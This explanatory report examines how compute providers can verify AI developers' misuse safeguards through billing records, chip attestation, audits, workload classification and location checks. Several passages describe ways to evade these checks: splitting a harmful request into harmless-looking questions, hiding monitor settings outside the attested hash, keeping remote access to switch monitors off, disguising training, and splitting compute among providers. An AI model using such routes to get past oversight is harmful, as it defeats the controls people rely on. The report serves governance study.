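# Which misuse safeguards a compute provider can verify as a condition of service

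## Compute providers, misuse safeguards and kinds of proof

A compute provider is a company that supplies the computing power that artificial intelligence (AI) models run on. It may sell the chips, house the machines, rent them out over a network, or run models for customers. Its customers include developers, the companies that train or serve AI models. The developers' own customers, called end users, usually have no contract with the compute provider.

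Large models need many chips, so a compute provider can set conditions on developers beyond payment. It could make misuse safeguards a condition of service, supplying computing power only to developers that maintain them. These safeguards are measures to stop people from using a model for serious harm, such as attacks on computer systems or weapons work. The provider can easily write this condition into a contract, but checking whether a developer meets it is harder. The difficulty depends on the safeguard and on how much of the machine the provider controls.

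### Training, serving and weights

The AI models discussed here are networks of simple calculating units, and their weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections between units. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers set these weights. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model with less computing and more human labour, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. The result is a set of files that anyone with access can copy.

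Serving a model, also called inference, means loading its weights onto chips and computing an answer to each request. A developer can keep the weights private and let outsiders send requests through an interface, or publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight".

Some safeguards are in the weights themselves, because post-training can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. Others are in the software and staff around the model, including filters that block harmful requests or answers, checks on who holds an account, logs that someone reads, and people who can close accounts. Someone who copies the weights and runs them on other machines gets none of the developer's external safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists among the basic difficulties of open-weight models that users can "trivially" disable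 external safeguards and freely tamper with the model.

The safeguards inside the weights last little longer, since anyone who has a copy can train it further. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern models at the serving stage, found that this fine-tuning removes the controls inside a model, while controls on the platform outside it can persist. Those outside controls persist only while the model runs on a platform that applies them. Copies also cannot be recalled. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes open-weight models as having "no undo button" because people can go on copying and sharing the weights indefinitely. A stolen copy differs from a published one mainly in how many people have it at first.

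### Four kinds of provider

Compute providers differ a good deal in what they control once the developer starts work.

A chip vendor designs and sells processors. The buyer then owns them and decides what runs on them, so the vendor's natural opportunity to set conditions is at the sale, though a contract can extend its influence. In July 2026 Nvidia, the largest vendor of AI chips, introduced a programme in which it commits to pay for part of the capacity of new data centres and guarantees the operator a minimum revenue, in return for a share of the revenue above that minimum. Its commitments came to $36 billion by 26 July, typically over six years. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash*, the Wall Street Journal later reported that Nvidia had told some of these partners to lease its chips only to customers it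 approved. Some partners reportedly objected that the choice of customers was theirs, and some people at Nvidia worried about antitrust law. Nvidia denied having paused the programme. The reported aim was to spread capacity over several smaller AI companies for commercial reasons, not to prevent misuse. The episode still illustrates that a vendor can set conditions beyond the sale while it is funding a data centre, and that it meets resistance when it does.

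A data-centre landlord supplies the building, electricity, cooling and network connection, and the tenant brings its own machines. The landlord can meter electricity use, monitor who enters and, as a last resort, cut the power, but it has no login on the tenant's computers.

In infrastructure rental, the customer remotely uses machines that the provider owns. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), published by the US standards agency NIST, set out a division of control that the industry still recognises. The customer can run any software, including its own operating system, and controls that system, the storage and the applications. The provider controls the underlying hardware and the layer that shares it among customers. The provider therefore knows which customer has which machines and for how long, and can take them away, but it normally cannot see what the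 customer computes on them.

In a managed model service, by contrast, the cloud company runs the model and customers only send requests to it. In Mell and Grance's terms this is "software as a service", where the customer controls neither the servers nor the operating system and can change at most a few settings. Because requests and answers pass through the provider's systems, the provider can operate the safeguards directly and has much less need to check whether someone else does.

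A company can fall into more than one of these categories. A cloud company may rent machines to a developer and also run that developer's model as a managed service, with very different powers in each role. Many developers run their own data centres and so act as their own compute providers. In that case, only an outside supplier, such as the chip vendor, can set a condition of service.

### Providers as intermediaries

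*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), the best-known case for giving compute providers a part in AI safety, proposes that governments use providers as intermediaries, much as they use banks to combat money laundering. Its definition of a provider is narrower than the one above. It covers firms that own and operate data centres, including those that serve only themselves, but not services that offer ready-made models.

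Compute providers could take on four roles. As a securer, the provider protects the developer's weights, algorithms and data with physical and network security, while the developer remains responsible for its own staff and access rules. As a record keeper, it retains the information it already collects about customers and their use of machines, so that investigators can trace a model or an incident to a real company. As a verifier, it checks who the customer is and whether the work on the machines matches what the customer declared. As an enforcer, it slows, limits or cuts off a customer that breaks the rules. Airlines already do something close to all four for governments, since they maintain security plans, keep passenger records, check identities and deny boarding.

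The researchers deliberately separated verification from enforcement. A provider might cut off a customer because of a police tip without verifying anything itself, or it might respond to a breach it did verify with a fine or a report to the regulator. The researchers also rated some roles as much more feasible than others.

Heim and colleagues propose all this as a conceptual model, not a policy blueprint ready for use, and they ask readers whether providers should take on these roles at all. Their worked example, US Executive Order 14110, required developers of very large models to report to the government, but it is no longer in force. They also note that when a developer owns its machines, provider and developer are one company and have reason to collude. For such cases they suggest inspections by regulators and protection for whistleblowers.

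Providers can carry out one part of the scheme without waiting for a government. Heim and colleagues point out that providers can enforce their own terms of service, and could expand those terms to cover how customers develop and use AI.

### Four candidate conditions

A provider that wanted to do this would have four main safeguards to choose from. The first is weight protection, which requires the developer to guard the model's weights against theft by outsiders and by its own staff. The second is a monitored interface, which requires the developer to serve the model only through an interface where an abuse monitor checks requests and answers for signs of misuse. The monitor is software, sometimes backed by human reviewers. The third is a know-your-customer check, a banking term for verifying who a customer is. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) includes the customer's ultimate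 owners, key personnel and stated purpose in this check. The fourth is non-release, which requires the developer to promise not to publish the weights.

Know-your-customer checks can happen at two levels. The provider can check the developer, with whom it has a contract. It can also require the developer to check the end users, but then it has to find out whether the developer does so.

The four conditions depend on one another. Monitoring and identity checks apply only when a model is used on the developer's own service. A provider that required a monitored interface but set no conditions on theft or release would do nothing about misuse by people who run a copy elsewhere.

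### Four kinds of proof

A provider has four ways to learn whether a developer is meeting a condition of service. It makes sense for the provider to rank them by how little it has to rely on the developer's word.

The strongest proof is the records a provider keeps in running its own business: contracts, bills, chip use, power and network traffic. Cloud services meter their customers' use by design. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes using this metering for export control, with cloud companies adding up the computing each customer has received from allocation logs, billing records and usage figures. The developer does not write these records and has little chance to falsify the basic ones. But they measure quantity, so a bill for ten thousand chip-hours looks the same whether or not a filter was running. As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes,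 they also cover only the provider's own machines. They contain nothing about what the same customer does on its own premises or with a competitor.

The next kind of proof is attestation, a signed statement from a chip that identifies the software loaded on it. The provider has to trust the chip's maker and the security of the hardware, but it learns something about the content of a workload that billing records don't show. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes using attestation to verify that particular safeguards run alongside a deployed model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that chips sign certificates of how they produced their results, and it includes a countermeasure against operators who show the good certificates and delete the others. The possibility of such selective disclosure is a reason to rank attestation below the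 provider's own records, because a genuine certificate covers only one machine and doesn't show what machines without certificates were doing.

An independent audit is an outside assessor's check of whether a control exists and worked over a stated period. Auditors can interview staff, review written procedures and test the filter, which meters and chips cannot do. The reliability of the result depends on how much access the auditor has. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, set out four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI developers. At the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on information from the company, and only at the highest can it rule out material deception. They put the best current practice at the first level and consider the third and fourth not yet feasible. They also warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks because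 developers constantly change their systems. A provider that accepts an audit certificate today is therefore usually relying on a careful but dated assessment of what the developer chose to show.

The weakest proof is a warranty, a contractual promise that the provider cannot check itself and that is backed only by penalties. It deters breaches if they are likely to be discovered and the penalty is severe. It is less useful against a leak of model weights, because the penalty comes after the weights have been copied.

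The ranking orders the kinds of proof by trust, and ranking them by how much they can cover would nearly reverse it. Records cover only what passes through the provider's own facilities. Attestation can identify software, and an audit can examine the conduct of a whole company. A warranty can cover anything the parties write into it, including what the developer will do next year on someone else's machines. Because the most trusted kinds of proof tend to cover the least, a provider will usually end up using a mixture.

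### Three questions about any safeguard

Saying that a safeguard has been "verified" can mean that it is in place, that it covers all traffic to the model and all copies of the weights, or that it stops or catches the misuse it is for.

Attestation can show a compute provider that monitoring software is loaded on its own machines, but not whether the developer serves the model elsewhere without it or how well the software detects misuse. Suppose a developer rents two thousand chips and agrees to run an abuse monitor on everything the model receives. The chips return valid statements that the monitor is loaded on every machine. But the developer also serves one large business client from machines at a second cloud company, where it never installed the monitor, and the first provider's records don't cover that site. Meanwhile, an end user who wants help with a break-in splits the request into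 ten questions that each look harmless, and the monitor passes all ten.

Ansari's survey suggests that this gap is common. He rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and enforcing rules at the serving stage, and judged that the technology behind fifteen was already in commercial production. The rating covered availability, not completeness or resistance to attack. He found the mechanisms ready only where the company serving the model cooperated and the user had low or moderate skill. None was adequate against a serving company with a state's resources, which could subvert the attestation or lie about which model it was running. These are mostly one researcher's judgements, based on four vendors' documentation; a second rater checked seven of the twenty and agreed exactly on five. The general pattern is still plausible, because commercial suppliers built these tools for customers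 who want them to work.

In the example, the provider could close part of the gap by requiring a warranty that the developer has disclosed every site where the model runs, and by having an auditor compare that list with the developer's accounts. To learn whether the monitor catches a job split into ten questions, somebody would have to send it such jobs and count the failures. A landlord or chip vendor can't do this because it lacks access to the live service.

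## What a provider can see of its customers' work

To learn what providers' ordinary business records contain, Heim and colleagues read the privacy policies of large and small compute providers and interviewed six of them between October 2023 and February 2024. They concluded that a provider can use these records to work out roughly what kind of AI work a large customer is doing and how much.

### The records

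The table gives the main records and how easily a customer could distort each, largely following Heim and colleagues' assessment.

| Record | What it reveals | How easily a customer can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment details | Who is paying, and from where | The customer can fake much of it |
| Number and type of chips, and the network that joins them | Whether a job of a given size is possible | Very hard or impossible |
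| Hours of use | An upper limit on the size of the job | Very hard or impossible |
| Power draw | How hard the machines are working | Possible, but wastes a lot of computing |
| Traffic between machines | Which machines share a job, and hints of its type | Possible, but may waste a lot of computing |
| Traffic in and out of the cluster | Whether machines elsewhere take part in the job | Possible, by changing what it sends |
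| Activity inside the chips | Roughly how many operations they perform | Possible, but probably wastes computing |

Chip counts and hours are the most reliable of these records, and identity details are the least reliable because the customer supplies most of them. A customer can give a false address or act through a shell company, so know-your-customer rules require more than the details on a billing form.

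Power draw is useful mainly because it is hard to hide, and even a data-centre landlord can measure it. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives the example of BLOOM, a language model whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, or a steady 150 kilowatts. Climate simulations and financial modelling can also draw a lot of power for long periods. Ansari found no published figures for how often a power monitor would mistake such work for AI training.

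Providers meter the traffic in and out of a cluster, and some bill for it. The volume and timing of this traffic can suggest that machines at another site are working on the same job. Metering is also relevant to the theft of model weights, because a stolen copy would leave the cluster as outbound traffic.

How much a provider can see of its customers' work depends on how it rents out the machines. If it runs its own layer of software beneath the customer's operating system, it can use that layer to read some of the chips' activity. With "bare metal" machines, the customer is responsible for all the software, and the provider has to rely on its control of the network and on outside measurements such as power use. A vendor that has sold its chips outright normally sees only its own sales records.

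In 2024, Heim and colleagues assessed what providers could do with the records. They considered identity checks likely feasible for customers that rent on a large scale, provided the process is rigorous. They thought providers could probably recognise large training and serving jobs, and could measure a customer's compute use by several methods. But they judged that a provider could not verify the details of a customer's code or data without observing them directly.

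That last rating matters most for misuse safeguards. An abuse monitor is software, so checking whether a developer runs one means checking its code. The same limit affects how a provider can respond to a breach. Heim and colleagues rated closing a customer's account as highly feasible, but a provider that cannot see the code cannot single out one model running in that account.

### Telling training from serving

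A provider can at least try to identify what kind of job its machines are running, which Heim and colleagues call workload classification. This is relevant to misuse because a monitored interface matters only when a developer serves a model, so the provider has some reason to check a developer's claim that it uses a cluster only for training.

A provider can most simply infer a customer's work from what the customer rented. A customer that asks for tens of thousands of AI chips on a very fast network probably intends to train a large model. The provider can classify work more closely by how the machines behave. In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected a large training run to keep its chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with regular traffic between machines and little traffic to the internet. Serving a model should look different, because requests arrive from outside whenever users send them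 and the answers go back out. Post-training that rewards good answers is harder to tell apart from serving, because the model generates large numbers of answers for scoring, much as it does for users. Heim and colleagues warned that these patterns change with algorithms and hardware, so a provider would have to keep updating its methods.

Both Heim and colleagues and Ansari cite an accuracy of 95% for automatic classifiers that distinguish AI jobs across ten model designs. Researchers trained these classifiers on the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which contains measurements from more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips. Other groups reached similar accuracy on other kinds of heavy computing, some using only power data.

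These results may not carry over to a commercial data centre. Heim and colleagues point out that the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, so the software and data were more uniform than a provider would meet in practice. The researchers also used few types and sizes of hardware. And telling ten model designs apart is a different task from telling whether a very large model is being trained or served.

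Even a true accuracy of 95% could be too low. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 jobs, ten of which are large training runs, and its classifier misjudges 5% of the training runs and 5% of the other jobs. It would flag nine or ten of the training runs along with about 50 other jobs, so most of its alarms would be false. The problem shrinks if the provider first excludes customers with too few chips to matter, who are nearly all of its customers. Heim and colleagues also suggest asking the remaining customers to declare what they are doing. The provider would then follow up where a declaration conflicts with the classifier's result or the classifier is unsure.

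All of this assumes that the customer isn't trying to fool the classifier. Ansari found in 2026 that nobody had systematically tested classification against customers who disguise their work, for instance by making AI training resemble something else. He rated the method as ready for use with cooperative customers but as needing more engineering for others. Heim and colleagues list some possible disguises, including unusual number formats, deliberately inefficient algorithms and altered traffic to outside networks. They argue that disguise is expensive because it wastes part of a training run that costs tens of millions of dollars. That is a reasonable argument about incentives, but a provider can't use it to estimate how often a determined customer would succeed.

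### Counting operations

Compute accounting asks how much computing a customer used, whatever it was for. The unit is the operation, a single multiplication or addition. The basic estimate is

operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

where utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the job achieves in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

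Take a customer that rents 10,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and utilisation is 35%. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the total is

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations.

The provider knows the chips and the hours from its own billing system and the peak speed from the manufacturer's specifications. It has to assume the utilisation unless it can measure it, and its estimate changes in proportion. At 50% utilisation, the same rental comes to 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations. The firmest figure is the upper limit on the size of any job, which is the 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations these machines could have performed at 100% utilisation.

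A provider can improve the estimate with measurements. AI chips contain counters that track how many instructions they execute, though reading them may require the manufacturer's tools. The provider can also measure the flow of data to and from a chip's memory. Power use is a less precise measure because it doesn't rise in proportion to the work done.

The number of chips needed also depends on the assumed speed of each chip. Heim and colleagues estimate that a training run of 10²⁶ operations would need around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days at 34% utilisation, which implies a peak speed of about 6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip. At the 10¹⁵ in the example above, the same run would need roughly 38,000 chips at the same utilisation. A provider that wants to compare customers therefore has to fix its assumptions in advance.

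Regulators have used such totals as thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the now revoked US Executive Order 14110 set its reporting threshold for training runs at 10²⁶. The example's 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations would fall between the two if they all went into training one model, but they could also have gone into a dozen smaller training runs, or three months of serving a model that the developer trained elsewhere.

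A provider can learn little about misuse from the total computing a customer uses. Heim and colleagues argue that new and possibly dangerous capabilities tend to appear first in models that take a lot of computing to train, so a large training total is a reason to look more closely at the developer. When a customer is serving a model, the total roughly indicates how many copies are running and how fast. But a request for help with a break-in takes about as much computing as a harmless request of the same length.

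The count is more useful for checking what a developer has declared. If a developer says it trains one model of a certain size on a cluster, but the cluster performs three times the operations that would need, the developer needs to explain the difference. Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe a stricter version for treaties between states in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Inspectors would rerun parts of the declared work on a separate trusted cluster to confirm it was genuine, then check that all the declared work added up to the total that power meters and similar sensors implied. Baker and colleagues caution that this method has unsolved technical problems. It would also need trusted clusters, which a commercial provider has little reason to build for one customer's contract.

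### Splitting work among providers

A customer can evade the count by splitting work among providers so that none of them sees all of it. This resembles structuring in banking, where a customer avoids a report on one large deposit by making several small ones.

In the example, the developer could split the training run across three providers, renting 3,333 chips from each. Each provider would count about 0.9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the European threshold, although the whole run is nearly three times the threshold. The developer could also rent all 10,000 chips from one provider for 30 days, then move the partly trained model to a second provider and later to a third, with each provider counting the same amount.

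A customer that moves a training run from one provider to the next is easier to catch than one that splits it among several at once. Heim and colleagues recommend that providers record the rate of computing as well as the total. A provider that sees 10,000 chips running at full capacity for a month can tell that the customer would pass the threshold within weeks at that rate, even if the customer leaves before then. The rate is less informative when the customer splits the work among three providers at once, because each has only a third of the chips. But machines at the three sites have to exchange data during training, and a provider may notice unusually heavy traffic in and out of its cluster.

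Heim and colleagues also give a more general reply. They expect each new generation of leading models to need about ten times as much computing as the last. If the threshold is slightly above today's models, a developer would need more than ten providers to keep each share of the next model below it, and few companies can supply that many chips. This argument works well for the very largest training runs but is weaker for models just over the threshold, such as the one in the example, which needs only three providers.

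It hardly applies to serving, because copies of a finished model can answer requests without communicating with each other, whereas the parts of a training run have to work together. A developer could therefore serve some users from a second cloud company, as in the earlier example, with almost no loss of efficiency.

Providers could catch some of this splitting by pooling their records. Heim and colleagues think this is practical because few companies can supply computing on this scale, but they note that sharing customer details raises commercial and antitrust problems. Ansari describes a simpler proposal, by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, under which a single provider would add up each customer's chip-hours across its own accounts and issue warnings at set fractions of a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. This would catch a customer that opens several accounts with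 one company, if the company can link them.

### Encryption, contracts and constitutional limits

A provider could try to fill these gaps by inspecting the work itself, but its own privacy protections often prevent this. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu 2025), an article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, compares the technical protections and privacy terms of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Amazon and Microsoft let customers hold their own encryption keys, and a provider without the key cannot read the files it stores. Google encrypts stored customer content by default. All three also offer confidential computing, which keeps the provider from reading data while the machine processes it.

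Contracts further limit what a provider can see. Amazon undertakes not to access or use customer content without the customer's consent, except where the law requires it, but its acceptable-use policy reserves the right to investigate suspected violations. A provider can therefore have the right to investigate a customer but need that customer's consent to read the relevant content. Microsoft denies its staff access to customer data by default and states that it builds no backdoors for governments. Google's terms are looser and allow it to process customer data to "provide, secure, and monitor" its services.

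Lu's main argument is about governments ordering providers to monitor customers. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches. Lu argues that it probably doesn't cover usage figures such as the amount of computing purchased, because customers knowingly give them to the provider in the ordinary course of business. The precedent is *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), in which the Supreme Court declined to protect the phone numbers that a caller dials. Lu concludes that forcing a provider to search the content of encrypted files could be unconstitutional, because customers who encrypt their data have taken deliberate steps to keep it private, and because the Court has been more willing in recent mobile phone cases to protect large stores of personal digital data.

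She draws a similar line under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The government can usually require companies to disclose plain facts, such as the date and size of a training run. It would have a harder time requiring a provider to judge whether a model could serve malicious purposes, because that is an opinion. She argues that forcing a provider to write software that breaks its own encryption would compel it to express a message it rejects. Apple made this argument in 2016 when the FBI wanted help unlocking an attacker's iPhone, but the FBI unlocked the phone another way and the court never settled the question.

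These are predictions about law that courts have not yet applied to AI computing. Lu acknowledges the legal scholar Orin Kerr's long-standing argument that encryption by itself creates no constitutional right to privacy. Her practical conclusion, that policymakers face a trade-off between what is easy to measure and what is closely related to the risk, is more certain.

The constitutional limits apply to the government, so they restrain a commercial supplier much less. Lu discusses cases in which Google and Facebook searched their own platforms for images of child sexual abuse. The courts treated these as private searches because the companies had their own business reasons and no law compelled them to look. A compute provider that checks its own conditions of service could make the same argument. The argument would be weaker if the provider began searching customers' data mainly because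 a government wanted it to.

Under a voluntary condition of service, encryption and the contract are the practical limits on what a provider can see. The provider could write a right of inspection into the contract. Heim and colleagues advise that even collecting more detailed usage data needs clear terms about how the provider will gather, store and use it. But developers choose a cloud partly for its promise of confidentiality, and a provider that demanded to read their code and data would probably lose business to one that didn't.

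### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

In 2025 Microsoft had to find out, without looking at a customer's data, whether the customer had broken its terms. The customer was a military intelligence unit, not an AI developer, but Microsoft relied on the same kinds of records a provider would use to check a developer.

After press reports and employee complaints about the Israeli military's use of Microsoft technology in Gaza, the company ran an internal review and hired an outside firm to help. They interviewed dozens of employees and examined documents. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that this first review had found no evidence that the Israeli defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms of service. It added that it could not see software that customers ran on their own servers, or the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supplied.

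On 6 August, *The Guardian* reported that the Israeli military was using Microsoft's Azure cloud service to store phone calls gathered through mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit such use. According to CTech, an Israeli business news site, the reporting attributed about 8,000 terabytes of stored data to Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. On 15 August, Microsoft opened a second review under the law firm Covington & Burling.

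Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees on 25 September that the reviewers had not opened the ministry's content (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). They worked from Microsoft's business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. These contained evidence that supported parts of the reporting, including figures for the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. Microsoft then disabled specified subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services.

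Smith also thanked *The Guardian*, whose sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". Storage records show how many terabytes a customer keeps and where, but not whether the contents are phone calls. Once the newspaper had alleged what the data was, the records could support the allegation. Microsoft had presumably been billing for the storage throughout, but had not publicly treated it as a sign of a breach.

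The case also exposes a weakness in relying on a provider's internal records: the provider's staff write the emails and answer the interviewers' questions, although customers have little influence over the billing system. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft launches investigation into alleged Israeli military surveillance using Azure*, which summarises the newspaper's reporting, senior executives worried that some employees in Israel had concealed what they knew during the first review. When Microsoft's country manager in Israel left in May 2026, the Israeli newspaper *Globes* reported that the company had investigated whether its local office was open enough with headquarters about the ministry's use of its systems (recounted in The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation*, 2026). Microsoft's public findings did not mention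 the departure.

Cutting off the service had limits. Datamation's *Microsoft Blocks Israeli Military Access to AI and Cloud* reports that the unit had moved the data off Microsoft's servers within days of the August report, weeks before the company acted. Intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to a request for comment. The military also controlled hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, and Microsoft would not tell the Associated Press, whose report SecurityWeek carried, how it would stop the military from moving the surveillance work to one of them.

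Covington & Burling's final findings in June 2026 matched the interim ones, and the reviewers still had not examined the data. According to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026), Microsoft announced changes including stricter reviews before it signs national-security contracts, continuing checks on customers in conflict zones and a closer look at how it manages staff security clearances in some countries. It also opened a new channel for employees to report concerns anonymously.

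## What chips can prove about software and location

A provider's own records show how much computing a customer used but almost nothing about the code that ran. Recent AI chips and server processors can supply some of the missing evidence by signing statements about the software loaded on them. The time a chip takes to answer a signal also limits how far it can be from the sender.

### How attestation works

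Attestation depends on a secret signing key that the manufacturer builds into each chip. The chip signs messages with this key, which nobody can read out by normal means. Anyone can use the matching public key to check a signature, but not to forge one. The manufacturer also issues a certificate showing that the public key belongs to a genuine chip.

When the machine starts, the hardware measures each piece of software before running it by computing a hash, a short string calculated from the file's contents. Changing a single letter of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody has a practical way to make a second file with the same one.

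A verifier, such as a compute provider, then sends the chip a random number. The chip returns a signed report containing that number and the measurements. Because the number is new each time, a developer can't save a report on the approved software and send it again after changing the software.

Finally, the verifier checks the signature and certificate, and compares the measurements with a list of approved values. Nvidia runs an online service that does this for its own chips and issues a signed token that other software can rely on.

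A match verifies only what the approved list covers. According to Converge Digest, Nvidia's reference values correspond to particular builds of the chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip. A match therefore shows that the chip is genuine and its firmware unaltered, but not whether the developer is running an abuse monitor.

The measurement has to include the operating system and the applications to cover the monitor. Server processors from Intel and AMD can do this by measuring a whole virtual machine, a self-contained software computer, as it starts. An auditor could supply the approved value by reading the monitor's source code, building the program from it and giving the provider the resulting hash. Each update to the monitor would change the hash, so the auditor would have to review every new version, or the provider would have to trust the developer about new versions.

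A matching hash also doesn't rule out evasion. If the monitor reads its settings from a file the hash doesn't cover, the developer could set the blocking threshold so high that the monitor never blocks a request. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the running monitor won't change the hash either, because it is taken at startup.

The verifier also depends on the chip's maker. Intel offers a service for checking Nvidia's chips, and customers can run part of it on their own machines, but the checker still gets its reference values and certificate status from Nvidia.

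### Confidential computing

Attestation is usually part of confidential computing, in which the hardware encrypts a program's memory with a key that only the hardware holds. The company operating the machine controls the surrounding software but can read that memory only in encrypted form. In Nvidia's documentation, attestation verifies the hardware before confidential computing protects the data, code and models in use. A developer can follow the same order with its weights by storing them encrypted and releasing the decryption key only to a machine whose attestation report matches the approved list.

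This removes the provider's remaining technical means of reading the workload, although the provider keeps its own business records. But it also lets the developer prove facts about the workload without revealing it. For example, a developer could show that a machine received the weights only after loading a particular monitor, and the provider would never see the weights or any user's request. With enough care, a developer could build a whole serving system this way, so that requests reach the model only through measured software.

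Confidential computing is designed to protect a customer from the operator of the machine, but a provider enforcing a condition of service needs assurance about the customer. The developer writes the software inside the protected area and may have left itself a way in. If the approved version lets the developer's engineers log in remotely, they can switch off the monitor after the report has gone out, and the next report will still match the approved version. An auditor therefore has to check that the measured software contains a monitor and doesn't allow this kind of access.

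### What current chips support

In May 2026, Nvidia made a monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence generally available to owners of its data-centre chips (Nvidia, 2026). The customer installs a small program on each server to send readings such as power, temperature, utilisation and hardware errors to Nvidia's cloud service. Nvidia published the program's source code so that outsiders could examine it. The service's early customers included the cloud companies Lambda and IREN.

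Fleet Intelligence works on three generations of Nvidia chips, but Nvidia offers the service's attestation feature only on the newer two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. A provider that rents older Hopper chips, such as the H100, can't use the service to verify their firmware.

Large models run on many chips at once, and confidential computing covered single AI chips before it covered jobs shared among several. Multi-chip jobs were still not covered when *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* appeared in April 2025, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation of chips would cover them.

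Chips are much further from proving what they computed than from proving what software they loaded. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari considers the counters already in Nvidia's chips the cheapest way to meter a chip's work but also the easiest to manipulate, because Nvidia built them to help engineers find faults and software can reach them through the firmware. He found no working prototype of a tamper-resistant meter.

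### Physical attacks

In 2025, several groups of academic researchers published attacks on the protected memory of Intel and AMD server processors that require physical access to the machine. Some of the attacks recovered keys that the processors use to sign attestation reports. Intel and AMD replied that they had not designed these protections to resist someone with physical access. That leaves the machine's operator responsible for its physical security.

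How much these attacks matter to a provider depends on who holds the machine. In infrastructure rental, the provider holds it, so the developer has little opportunity to tamper with it. The attacks then mainly threaten the developer, whose weights are in the protected memory. The provider still has to consider keys extracted elsewhere, but it can guard against them by accepting reports only from chips in its own inventory. Attestation is weakest when a vendor sells chips outright or a landlord houses a tenant's machines, because the developer then physically controls the hardware that is supposed to provide evidence about the developer.

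Ansari argues that hardware for enforcing rules on AI should make tampering leave traces but need not make it impossible. The International Atomic Energy Agency applies the same standard when it verifies nuclear sites. A provider could adopt this standard by combining attestation with visits to check that seals on the machines are unbroken. This approach suits a landlord or cloud company, whose staff are already in the building, better than a vendor with customers in dozens of countries.

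### Checking location by signal delay

A chip can also provide evidence of where it is. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures the time between the two. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 km a second, so the greatest possible distance is

distance ≤ 300,000 km per second × round-trip time ÷ 2.

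If the reply takes 1 millisecond, the chip is at most 300,000 km/s × 0.001 s ÷ 2 = 150 km away. The true distance is normally shorter, because light travels about a third slower in optical fibre, cables rarely run straight, and the chip needs time to sign.

A customer can delay a reply to make a chip look farther away, but can't speed it up to make the chip look closer. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow reply may come from a distant chip or a congested network. For chips that should be in Singapore, a server there could rule out a move to mainland China, more than 2,000 km away, if it received a reply within 13 milliseconds. Using several servers in different places narrows the area, because the chip must be within the maximum distance implied by each server's reply time.

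Estimating a chip's location from how quickly it replies to a server assumes that only the chip holds its signing key. A customer that extracted the key could answer from a computer beside the server while the chip was on another continent. The server can rely on its own clock to time the reply, but a customer that controls the timing software could report a shorter delay than the real one.

A chip's location can help a provider check where a developer runs its model, but it doesn't show who is using the chip or for what. Suppose a developer tells its chip vendor that it uses its machines at two sites. If 500 of the chips respond to a location check from a third site, the vendor can ask about the discrepancy. This works only for chips that respond. If a developer disconnects a chip before moving it, the vendor can't tell whether the chip was moved or is broken, so somebody has to visit.

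### Nvidia's location software

In December 2025, Business Standard's *Nvidia builds location-check tech to curb smuggling of restricted AI chips* described Nvidia's location-verification software. The software would estimate a chip's location from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers, about as precisely as other internet-based location services. Customers could choose whether to install it. Nvidia said that it could only read the data and could not control or disable a chip remotely.

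That software became Fleet Intelligence. According to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), which draws on The Register, each Nvidia data-centre chip gets a digital certificate during manufacture. The chip's readings, including network delay, go to Nvidia's servers signed with that certificate. This is meant to let Nvidia and US export officials confirm that chips are still in the data centre named on their export licence.

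Nvidia has since required some customers to use the software. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported, citing Bloomberg, that Southeast Asian cloud companies had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, who get preferred access to chips. Participation was otherwise voluntary, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer that used the software.

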